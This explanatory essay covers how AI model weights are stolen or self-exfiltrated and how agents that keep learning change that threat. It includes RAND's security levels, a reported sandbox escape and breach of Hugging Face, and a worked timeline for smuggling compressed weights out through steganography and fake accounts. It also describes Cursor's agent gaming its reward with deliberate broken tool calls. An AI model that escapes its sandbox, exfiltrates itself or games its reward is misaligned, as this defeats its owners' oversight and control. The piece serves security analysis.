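# Theft and escape of AI systems that keep learning and remembering

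## What did theft and escape mean when a model was a fixed file?

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. The companies that build the most capable models guard that file against thieves, and researchers have asked whether a model might copy its own file out of the company by itself. Most of the rules and warnings about theft and escape were written when the file was nearly the whole system and didn't change between releases. Some newer systems keep learning after release, and what they learn may be stored partly in the file and partly in notes, records and procedures outside it.

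Suppose a company's AI agent, a model set up to carry out long tasks with software tools, has spent six months learning how the firm does its purchasing. An intruder copies either the model's file from last spring or the memory files the agent had written up to this morning. The model file would give the intruder a capable general-purpose model with no information about the firm's suppliers. The memory files contain a lot of text about those suppliers, but the text can't carry out any task until a model reads it. A few years ago it was obvious which copy would count as stealing the system, and the reasons are still the starting point for most security planning.

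### The file and the machines around it

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers, and puts those through a long series of multiplications and additions in which the weights stay fixed. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training sets the weights. A program scores the model's output, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this a huge number of times. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights at one moment. A training run produces many checkpoints, and a company releases one of them as its product.

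Running the finished model is called inference. Ordinary inference reads the weights without changing them, so a model has the same weights after a million questions as it had before the first.

An AI agent usually runs across three computers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, describes this arrangement in its 2024 post *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*. The inference server holds the model's weights and produces text on request. The scaffold server runs the harness, the software that calls the model repeatedly, manages its context (the text the model receives on each call) and carries out its tool calls. The execution server runs the agent's code.

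Suppose a user asks the agent to find out why a program crashes. The harness combines the request with the standing instructions and perhaps some retrieved documents, and sends them to the inference server. The server returns structured text, such as a command to open a log file. The harness may first pass the command to a second, more trusted model for a safety check. It then sends the command to the execution server, which never needs the weights. The harness adds the result to the context and calls the inference server again, and the loop continues until the task is done or the agent gets stuck.

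Small projects, however, often put the harness and the agent's code on the same computer. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, first built its hosted agent service in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, its engineers put the harness, the sandbox where Claude's code ran, and the session (a running log of everything that had happened) in a single container, an isolated software environment. If the container failed, the session was lost. Any code the model wrote also ran in the same container as the credentials. The engineers then separated these parts. Now, when a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

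"The machine the AI is running on" can mean either the execution server, where the agent's actions run, or the inference server, which holds its weights. The difference matters a good deal when discussing escape. Redwood Research gives the example of a Claude agent working on someone's laptop. The agent can run whatever it likes on the laptop, but its weights are in Anthropic's data centre, and it has no advantage over any other outside hacker in getting them. An agent that breaks out of its execution server reaches a wider network, but to copy its weights it must still get into the inference server, move the data out past whatever limits the company has set, and find somewhere to put it.

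An agent could steal its own weights in several ways. Some research requires weights to be on the server where the agent runs code, so the agent already has the file and needs only bandwidth and somewhere to send it. Otherwise it could attack the inference server over the network, which ordinary security should make difficult. Redwood Research thought the most promising route without help from employees was for the agent to alter the company's own code or infrastructure so that the inference server passes the weights along. That becomes realistic when AI does most of the work inside an AI company. Stealing the weights is a separate break-in from escaping the sandbox, and one can happen without the other. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their sandboxes during security tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face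 incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes stolen credentials and data and reports no copying of weights, though it does not expressly rule that out.

### Theft as RAND described it

The fullest account of theft in the older sense is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the policy research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. The study covers only the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, not training data, source code or the model's architecture (the layout of the network that the weights fill in).

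The focus on the weights had an economic reason. Training a leading model took thousands of processor-years, a vast body of text and technical know-how. The reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights contain the result of all that work. By RAND's account, a thief who has them needs only computing power to run the model, which costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

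A thief who has a model's weights can also get around the company's safeguards. The company can monitor how customers use the model only while it runs on the company's service, and the thief can train away any refusals the company built in. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained this in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

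RAND listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Many are ordinary computer crimes, such as exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords. Others involve bribery, a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider remote control of a computer, or, at the extreme, a military takeover of the building. Two of the 38, model extraction and model distillation, do not require access to the file. The attacker queries the model and uses its answers to reconstruct it or to train an imitation. So even in 2024, theft meant slightly more than copying a file, though the thief still wanted a set of weights.

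The study's most influential product is a scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should thwart | One measure RAND attached to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights on servers only, never on local devices |
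| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, with access only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, and the experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading companies were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. Companies do not publish their level, so this was a personal estimate by Thiergart, who co-led an industry effort to make SL5 possible.

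By RAND's standard the intruder at the purchasing firm should take last spring's weights. The memory files fall outside the study's scope.

### Escape as Leike described it

The standard definition of escape is a year older. In September 2023, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* that the most important question about a potentially misaligned model was whether it could exfiltrate itself. Exfiltration is the removal of data from a system without permission, and Leike (2023) asked whether the model could "steal" its own weights and copy them to a server that the model's owner does not control.

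The definition rests on control. Leike wrote that you control a model if you can take it down, restrict access to it, move it to another server or delete it. Harm may still happen, but you can stop it once you notice. You usually can't if the model is on someone else's server, even if you legally own the model, because the people who run that server may ignore you. The loss is also hard to reverse, since copies are easy to make and hard to find. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024, though people had leaked them. Leike's rule of thumb was to ask whether the model is running on your servers.

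Leike named three ways a model could escape: persuading an employee to copy its weights, tricking an employee into copying them, or exploiting flaws in the infrastructure that runs it. A model that can sustain itself outside, by renting servers and making copies, is dangerous only after it has escaped. Leike expected this to be easier than escaping, because far more people could do it, and concluded that measurement and security should focus on the escape itself.

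Leike offered two tests here, where the weights are and whether the owner can still stop the system. The rule of thumb works for a fixed file on the owner's server because the two tests then give the same answer, or nearly the same. Later writers have mostly kept the test about weights. In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, Goedecke imagines a new way for the same fixed file to escape. The model gets hold of its own weights and uploads them disguised as a new, freely downloadable model from an unknown start-up, so that hosting companies rush to run it.

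### Four assumptions

RAND's account of theft and Leike's account of escape both assume that the weights alone provide the capability, are large, are in one place, and do not change. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, so each needs to be tested separately for systems that keep learning.

RAND argued that stealing the weights was sufficient to get a working model, though the thief would also need computing power and the architecture. Leike thought an escaped model would need only to install and debug stolen or open-source inference software. Neither included the harness or an agent's accumulated notes among the requirements, presumably because in 2023 and 2024 a competent programmer could write a harness and few notes were worth having. A later RAND study covers algorithmic insights, the know-how that goes into building models, and sets out 44 attack vectors and a parallel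 scale of five levels. RAND considered these insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread around an organisation. However, they help a rival produce new weights, and are different from what an agent has learned while working.

RAND's most plainly stated assumption was that models are large. Leading models took up terabytes and would grow, which made unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, which would take about 23 days to transfer over a connection capped at one megabyte per second. Ten megabytes of notes would take ten seconds. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such caps work in practice and whether legitimate users would tolerate them. RAND's reasoning also implies that small files are harder to protect, since it considered the architecture harder to secure than the weights partly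 because it was small enough for an engineer to memorise.

Even when a model was a fixed file, its weights were not always in one place. RAND treated stray, less secure copies as an attack vector and advised companies to confine all copies to a few monitored systems. It also listed five settings in which a model needs protection, from the training cluster to servers on a customer's premises. As late as 2025, Thiergart noted that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops. Centralising the weights is recommended partly because the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can read them. If 50 employees have access and each is 98% certain not to leak the weights, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or a little over a third. Giving fewer people access reduces the risk, but this depends on having a file that can be locked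 away, and an agent needs access to its memory all day.

The assumption that the weights do not change is the least visible of the four, because RAND and Leike both left it implicit. When a company improves its model, it releases a new checkpoint and the old one stays as it was. A thief's copy therefore matches the company's model until the next release, so nobody had to ask how much the copy would come to differ from an original that was still learning. Leike did expect an escaped model to become outdated, but only because its former owner would build better models, which the escaped model probably could not match.

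A system that does not change is also easier to check. At SL3, RAND called for frequently comparing the system's configuration with a trusted baseline, so that any unexplained difference is a sign of tampering. If an agent writes to its memory every working day, the same check on that memory will raise an alarm every working day unless someone has decided in advance which differences to allow.

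## Where does the capability of a learning agent sit?

The purchasing agent from the earlier example does its job well because a general-purpose model reads six months of notes and runs inside software that can open the firm's order system. The model's weights take up about a million times as much space as the notes and are often held by a different company.

### Seven parts

The table lists the parts of a typical agent that learns on the job. The size of the base weights is taken from Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download. It has 1.04 trillion weights, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The other sizes are estimates from round numbers, assuming four bytes per token of English text, and could easily be ten times larger or smaller in a real system.

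| Part | How it changes | Who usually holds it | Typical size | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The developer trains and releases a new checkpoint | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | 1.04 trillion weights × 2 bytes ≈ 2.1 TB | No |
| Weight updates and adapters | Further training on new data | The developer, or a cloud company on a customer's behalf | Adapter: 52 million numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 105 MB. Update to every weight: up to 2.1 TB | No |
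| Retrieval store | People and agents add, edit and delete records | The customer or its hosting company | 1 million passages × 6 KB = 6 GB | The text, but not the search index |
| Memory files | The agent writes and rewrites notes as it works | The customer, or the company that runs the agent | 500,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 2 MB | Yes |
| Skills | The agent or a person writes and revises procedures | The customer, or a public collection | 100 skills × 20 KB = 2 MB | Yes |
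| Harness | Engineers, and sometimes other software, edit the code | The company that sells the agent, often with a copy on the user's computer | 100,000 lines × 40 bytes = 4 MB | Yes, given the source code |
| Tool state | Almost any action can change it | The customer and various outside services | Credentials: a few KB. Logs: 20 MB a day, or 1 GB in 50 days | Mostly |

The size of a weight update depends on the training method. If training changes every weight, the difference between the old and new checkpoints is as large as the checkpoint itself, at least before compression. An adapter is much smaller. Suppose one of the model's grids of weights has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular technique, leaves that grid unchanged and trains two thin grids of 8,192 by 16. Their product is a full-size correction, which the software adds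 to the original grid. The adapter needs only 262,144 numbers for that grid, 256 times fewer, and about 105 megabytes for 200 such grids. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, compares an adapter to one short iPhone video. However, two thin grids can express only a limited range of changes, and Transformer describes adapters as fine for small updates but inadequate for large changes of skill.

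In a retrieval store, the search index can be bigger than the text. A passage of 500 tokens takes up about two kilobytes. To find passages by meaning, the system usually stores an embedding with each one, which is a list of perhaps 1,024 numbers that software can compare with the embedding of a question. At four bytes per number, the embedding adds about four kilobytes.

The figure for memory files comes from *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a web post arguing that an agent can do most of its learning by writing notes. It imagines an agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each. After 50 days the notes fill half of a million-token context window, leaving the other half for the task at hand. The post treats this as close to a worst case, because most notes could point to longer documentation on disk. Even so, the notes come to two megabytes, about the size of a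 phone photo. If each task takes up 500,000 tokens of context, a day's ten tasks produce 20 megabytes of logs, 500 times as much text as the notes on them.

Those logs count as tool state when a service stores them for the agent. OpenAI's Conversations API, for example, keeps messages, tool calls and tool outputs so that an agent can pick up its work on another device, as AAIF's *Agent memory* explains. Tool state also includes scheduled jobs, open sessions and credentials. These take up little space and give the agent access more than skill. An agent that knows how to place an order still needs an open session in the order system to do it.

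Skills grow much as notes do. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), a test with five streams of 100 tasks, the agent gets feedback after each task and may write a new skill or revise an old one. It then starts the next task with the updated collection. A skill often includes scripts, so part of what the agent has learned can run as ordinary code.

The harness affects what a model achieves, and customers care about it, but it is easy to overlook because it is ordinary code too. According to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026), the coding product Cursor kept the agent harness that had made it popular when it became Grok Build on 30 November 2026. Software can also improve an agent automatically, though the improvements don't always last. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026) found that gains built up over repeated rounds only when the optimization process itself checked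 for regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work.

In practice the parts overlap. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may copy the same information into summaries, embeddings and caches, so deleting the original record may not remove it. A supplier's bank details could easily be in the retrieval store, the memory files and the logs at once.

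### Learning by changing the weights

An agent can keep learning after release either through training that changes its weights or by accumulating text while its weights stay fixed.

Changing a model's weights is technically easy, but new training tends to damage old knowledge. The same weights contribute to a huge number of different answers, so adjusting them for one purpose disturbs others. Researchers call the severe form of this catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that it is worse in larger language models.

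A model with two weights can show the problem. Its output is the first weight times the first input, plus the second weight times the second input, and both weights start at 1. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 2, which the model already gives. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. Training on B alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1, because a weight multiplied by zero has no effect on the error. The model now gets B right, but it answers 4 on task A. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and training finds them if the training data still includes examples of A.

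Developers do the same thing on a large scale, blending old data with new. This takes a lot of data and computing power, so it makes sense to collect changes and release them together. A single customer's day of work is also very little data to train on. If every piece of user feedback changed the weights, hostile users could soon teach the model to be racist, as Transformer notes. A provider saves money by running many customers' requests through one shared set of weights, and would lose much of that saving if each customer had a private set. Batches let a developer test changes before anyone uses them, whereas safety test results may go out of date if a model never stops learning.

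Google researchers have tried to avoid forgetting by redesigning the model. Their Titans design attaches a small memory module to a larger model and, during use, updates only the module's weights when it receives surprising input. A later design, Nested Learning, has layers that change at different speeds, so that fast layers can absorb new information while slow ones preserve the old. The test models had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the newer design probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

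### Cursor's five-hour loop

The best-documented commercial system that learns through its weights belongs to Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor started with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and learned from which suggestions users accepted. It learned by reinforcement learning, which gives the model's actions a numerical reward and adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

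In Cursor's simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 0.25. Cursor could release a checkpoint and collect data for the next step in 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

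Cursor then applied the method to Composer, its full coding agent. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint and turns users' reactions into rewards. It uses the rewards to update all the model's weights, then runs the result through a set of tests. If nothing has got significantly worse, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because this kind of training works best on data from the model being trained, and old sessions came from an older model.

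Cursor reported small gains. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The loop also taught the model bad habits. Cursor at first threw out examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed the fall in editing and changed the reward.

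Through this loop, the model learns what programmers in general want. All users get the same checkpoint, which stays fixed until the next one, so this is a very fast version of batch release. Jackson and colleagues were exploring versions for particular organisations, but nothing they describe would put one firm's supplier list into the weights. Most of Composer's training also takes place before release. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining (more of the general training on large amounts of data) followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor confirmed that Composer 2.5 starts from the same public Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. A rival can therefore download the base legally, and only the harness and the training on top of the base are Cursor's own.

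It is unclear whether the loop still runs. Daily Dose of Data Science dates Cursor's account to March 2026. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) presented the deal as a way to build stronger and cheaper models with SpaceX's computing power. The first result was Grok 4.6, an ordinary named release. Composer 2.5 was still in service on 5 November, when outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) recorded a fault in it.

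Elsewhere, weights mostly stay fixed between releases. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes language models as "trained in stages but deployed as mostly static artifacts". Google's Vertex AI service lets customers get their own weights by tuning Gemini models with adapters, but they have to set up that training deliberately. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. With a few weeks of 2026 left, there is no public sign that a leading lab has deployed a general-purpose model that updates its own weights as it works.

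### Learning by writing things down

Most products that appear to learn do so by saving text. When an agent finishes a task, it writes a few short notes for use in every session, such as the language a company prefers, and perhaps a longer record of what it did. In the next session, the harness puts the short notes into the context. The longer record stays on disk, and the agent searches it when needed. Claude and ChatGPT store memories in roughly this way. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also use compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary so that work can continue.

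Good notes are hard to write. The model has to identify what information it has that a fresh copy would lack, which of it will matter later, and how the fresh copy will react to it. Early versions of ChatGPT's memory saved many irrelevant facts. *Prosaic Continual Learning* says that Kimi K2.5 still brings up its notes when they aren't relevant, and predicts that this will improve as developers train models specifically to write and use memories.

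### What stored experience adds

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. Its six expert-checked tasks range from software engineering to disease forecasting, and each is a series of problems with a shared pattern that the agent has to discover. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other product groups. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers the database's quirks needs fewer queries. Halfway through, a database migration renames tables and reformats columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false.

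The baseline is the same system facing the same problem with no memory of the earlier ones. Asawa and colleagues define the gain as

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

If a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum score is 1, it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The weights are identical in both runs, so the gain measures what the accumulated state contributes.

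The best system, with a gain of 25.4%, was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no memory system, just the whole history of the task in its context. The methods are easier to compare using only the GPT-5.4 results, because the model stays the same. Keeping the whole history gave a gain of 20.1%. Mem0, which automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, gave 20.2%. A notepad that the model edited itself gave 7.8%. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gave 8.6% at more than three times the cost of keeping the history. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. That is a little too strong for Mem0, which matched plain context on gain and trailed only on total score, and the margins of error are wide.

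Stored experience often made agents perform worse. Memory systems turned a few cases into false general rules and supplied outdated beliefs. Agents also stuck to early mistakes after feedback showed they were wrong. Gains varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, gained 65.1% on sales prediction and 43.6% on the database task, more than any plain-context system on either task, so its harness clearly helped. The top-ranked plain-context system gained very little at poker, at adapting to a codebase or at drawing conclusions from medical studies. On the medical studies, spurious correlations seem to have misled every system tested.

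These results have some limits. Each series has tens of problems, far fewer than an agent would meet in six months at work. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may handle notes better. The researchers did not test any system that changes its weights.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the benefit of memory depends on the order and content of the tasks. It compared controlled streams, in which later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, with ordinary streams that didn't guarantee this. The tasks covered coding, online research and language reasoning, and none of the memory designs changed the model's weights. The designs' results differed clearly on the controlled streams and hardly at all on the ordinary ones. On ordinary streams and on new tasks held back for testing, gains were often limited, and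 memory sometimes lowered performance. A purchasing agent that deals with the same suppliers every week is closer to the controlled case, so it has much more to gain from its memory than an assistant that gets unrelated questions each day.

Other tests also had mixed results. In *AhaBench* (2026), researchers from Princeton, Tencent and Tsinghua University varied the experience that models had before taking the same test. Experience helped some models, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, whose score rose by 12.57, but every model lost much of its gain once the researchers withdrew their hints. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tests agents in a simulated physical world. Practice on basic tasks helped them substantially with harder tasks they hadn't seen, but more practice did not consistently help more.

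Part of the trouble is finding the right note. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) compares an ordinary retrieval system with an idealised one that always supplies the right evidence. The ordinary system answered 68.3% of questions correctly and the idealised one 93.3%, so better evidence would have corrected the answers to about a quarter of the questions. In systems that merged or rewrote their memories, it was also often unclear where a piece of information had come from.

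### Can good notes replace weight updates?

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that, for most practical purposes, a long context window plus documentation can give an agent the information it needs for its job. A firm can also keep its notes when a better model comes out, whereas it would have to retrain customised weights. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, holds the related view that simply scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

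The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. One argument for this view is that much of what an experienced employee knows is hard to put into words. Another is that reading a note only lets a model recombine abilities it already has, while training can give it new ones. *Prosaic Continual Learning* accepts much of this. It distinguishes having information from being intelligent, and says that under its scheme real gains in intelligence come only with the next model, but argues that new models arrive every few months anyway.

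Notes have a harder problem with facts that are relevant but don't look relevant. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* tests whether a system brings up a fact when the question only hints at it, and whether it combines new facts with old ones. For example, an agent with a note about a supplier's bankruptcy has to think to look for it when someone asks about delivery dates. The problem is smaller if the note is always in context, which may be why keeping whole histories in context did so well in Continual Learning Bench. But context is limited, and the imaginary agent would run out of room in 50 days at 10,000 tokens of notes a day, or in 500 days at 1,000 a day.

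The measurements don't settle the dispute. They count against many current memory systems, but the best result also came from a model with fixed weights reading text, and nobody tested a weight-updating system the same way. For a job that depends mainly on local facts, such as purchasing, notes look sufficient, and the agent's experience would then be stored in a few megabytes of readable files. The case for changing the weights is stronger when the job requires abilities the base model lacks.

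The two routes may also merge. *Cortex* (2026) describes a method for turning what a model gains from a text in its context into a weight update, while trying to preserve the model's other abilities. The model works through situations in which it would use the text, and training then builds the resulting behaviour into some of its layers. The method did well on five kinds of task, but using it continually or for large batches of lessons remains future work. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a similar hypothetical arrangement in which an agent keeps notes for an hour, trains the lessons into a copy of the model, and switches to the copy. The lessons from a morning's work would then move from a readable text file into weights, which nobody can read.

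## Is a model that keeps changing harder to steal piece by piece?

When an agent stores what it learns in its weights, those lessons are in the part of the system that is hardest to steal. Even a thief who controls the server has to get terabytes of data out unnoticed, which can take months. If the company keeps training the model meanwhile, the first pieces stolen may not work with the last ones. This protection is probably weak, though, and the thief may have much less to steal when the base model is public.

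### How long a theft takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a simple formula for the time a theft needs. Their attacker has already broken into the server that runs the model and can read the weights, but can't enter the building with a USB drive. The company inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide the stolen data inside the model's ordinary answers (a technique called steganography) and collect it through fake customer accounts. The theft then takes T days:

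T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits the average user receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of outgoing bits that can carry hidden data. The numerator is the amount of data that has to leave, and the denominator is the amount that can leave each day.

For a service that produces only text, Brown and colleagues assume ten pages a day per user, with 500 words on a page, six characters to a word and eight bits to a character, or 240,000 bits. They allow the attacker 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of 100 million daily users, and assume a tenth of the bits carry stolen data. The attacker can then extract 4.8 × 10⁹ bits a day, about 600 megabytes. For a model like GPT-4, they assume 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. Stealing it at that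 rate would take 6,000 days, more than 16 years. If the attacker first compressed the model to 1/32 of its size, it would take about 188 days.

The attacker also has to avoid detection on each of those days. If the chance of detection is p per day, the chance of finishing a T-day theft undetected is (1 − p)^T. If p is 0.001, the uncompressed theft succeeds about 0.2% of the time and the compressed one about 83% of the time. These figures depend heavily on p, which is a guess. If p were 0.01, the compressed theft would succeed only 15% of the time.

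They depend even more on what the service sends out. The table applies the same formula to the other uses that Brown and colleagues consider.

| What the average user receives per day | Bits per user | Time uncompressed | Time at 1/32 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 12.2 million | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 243 million | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
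| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A company can avoid the cases in the lower rows by producing speech and video on separate machines, so the servers holding the language model's weights never need a fast outside connection.

The formula leaves out some things that would help the defender. It treats the chance of detection as the same no matter how much the attacker tries to take. It also assumes that compressing the weights on the company's own server has no downside for the attacker, although somebody might notice the extra work. Brown and colleagues also assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. That is reasonable for a fixed model, since a language model with half its layers missing produces nonsense.

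### How far a thief can compress the weights

Companies already compress their models, often to half or a quarter of the original size, but they need the result to run quickly. A thief can accept a file that is slow to unpack and needs repair afterwards. Brown and colleagues replaced each small group of weights with a reference to the nearest entry in a shared table, then rebuilt the model and retrained it briefly to repair the damage. They tested the repaired model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

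| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | 56.5% |
| Compressed and retrained | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| Compressed and retrained | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| Compressed and retrained | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | 70.5% |
| Compressed and retrained | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| Compressed and retrained | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| Compressed and retrained | 1.5 | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, which made its file about 14 times smaller than the original. The retraining that repaired it used a billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01% of the model's original training data. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6%, so the knowledge had to come from the stolen file.

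But Qwen2-1.5B has only 1.5 billion weights, and the model in the worked example has 1,200 times as many. The assumed compression to 1/32 also means half a bit per weight, slightly beyond the most extreme test, in which the small model lost about a quarter of its margin over guessing. The 7-billion-weight model did even worse, although it got only a twentieth as much retraining. However, Brown and colleagues found that larger models could be easier to compress. They shrank Llama-3-70B by a factor of 160, to 0.1 bits per weight, with little error in the weights, but they did not test how well the rebuilt model answered questions. The 188 days is therefore a plausible but unmeasured figure for a large model.

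A company can also train a model to be harder to compress. Brown and colleagues tried this by penalising correlations between weights, because compression relies on repeated patterns. The penalty made the weights only 3–10% harder to compress, which would add less than three weeks to the 188 days.

### When the company scrambles the weights on purpose

A company with Cursor's five-hour update loop would deploy about 900 new checkpoints in 188 days. Even without retraining, a company can change its model's weights by rewriting them in a different form that computes exactly the same thing.

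In the attention layers of a language model, the model compares pairs of tokens to decide which earlier text matters for the next word. One grid of weights, W_Q, turns a token into a query, and another, W_K, turns a token into a key. The attention score depends on the product of the two grids, W_Qᵀ W_K, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Now take any grid O that has an inverse. Replace W_Q with O⁻ᵀ W_Q and W_K with O W_K, where O⁻ᵀ is the inverse of O with its rows and columns swapped. The new product is

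(O⁻ᵀ W_Q)ᵀ (O W_K) = W_Qᵀ O⁻¹ O W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

so every attention score stays the same. With single numbers instead of grids, a query weight of 6 and a key weight of 2 have the product 12. Halving the first and doubling the second gives 3 and 4, which also have the product 12. A thief who copies the query weight on Monday and the key weight after Tuesday's change has 6 and 4. Their product is 24, and the stolen layer no longer works.

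Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed this defence in 2023. In the version that Brown and colleagues studied, the server picks a new O at regular intervals, wipes the processor's memory and loads the re-encoded weights. They found that re-encoding isn't enough on its own, because the product has to stay the same for the model to keep working, and an attacker can use it to line up pieces from different dates. Getting a single layer to work again was easy in their experiments, although relearning all the layers at once was much harder. Adding random noise to the weights made recovery less accurate, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, and they expected a skilled attacker to filter it out.

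### When the model is really learning

Learning changes the function a model computes, so a thief can't rely on it staying constant during the theft. Suppose a thief copies a few layers each week from January to June. Each layer passes its output to the next, so in the finished copy, the layers taken in June receive input from January versions of layers that training has since changed in the original model. How much this matters depends on how much the weights changed between the two dates.

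A model's weights change surprisingly little under reinforcement learning. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) compared weights before and after single training steps in five models of 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. About 99% of the weights were identical to the last bit, and the figure stayed above 98% over eight steps.

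The cause is rounding. Most models run on BF16, a 16-bit number format in which a weight changes only if the update is larger than about 1/256 of the weight's size. A weight of 0.02, for example, has to move by about 0.00008. A typical step in this kind of training moves it by 0.000003, so the weight changes in the running model only after about 26 steps in the same direction. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small movements add up.

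The changes add up over a long run, but only for a minority of the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after complete training runs and found between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, had kept 86% of its base model's weights after more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged.

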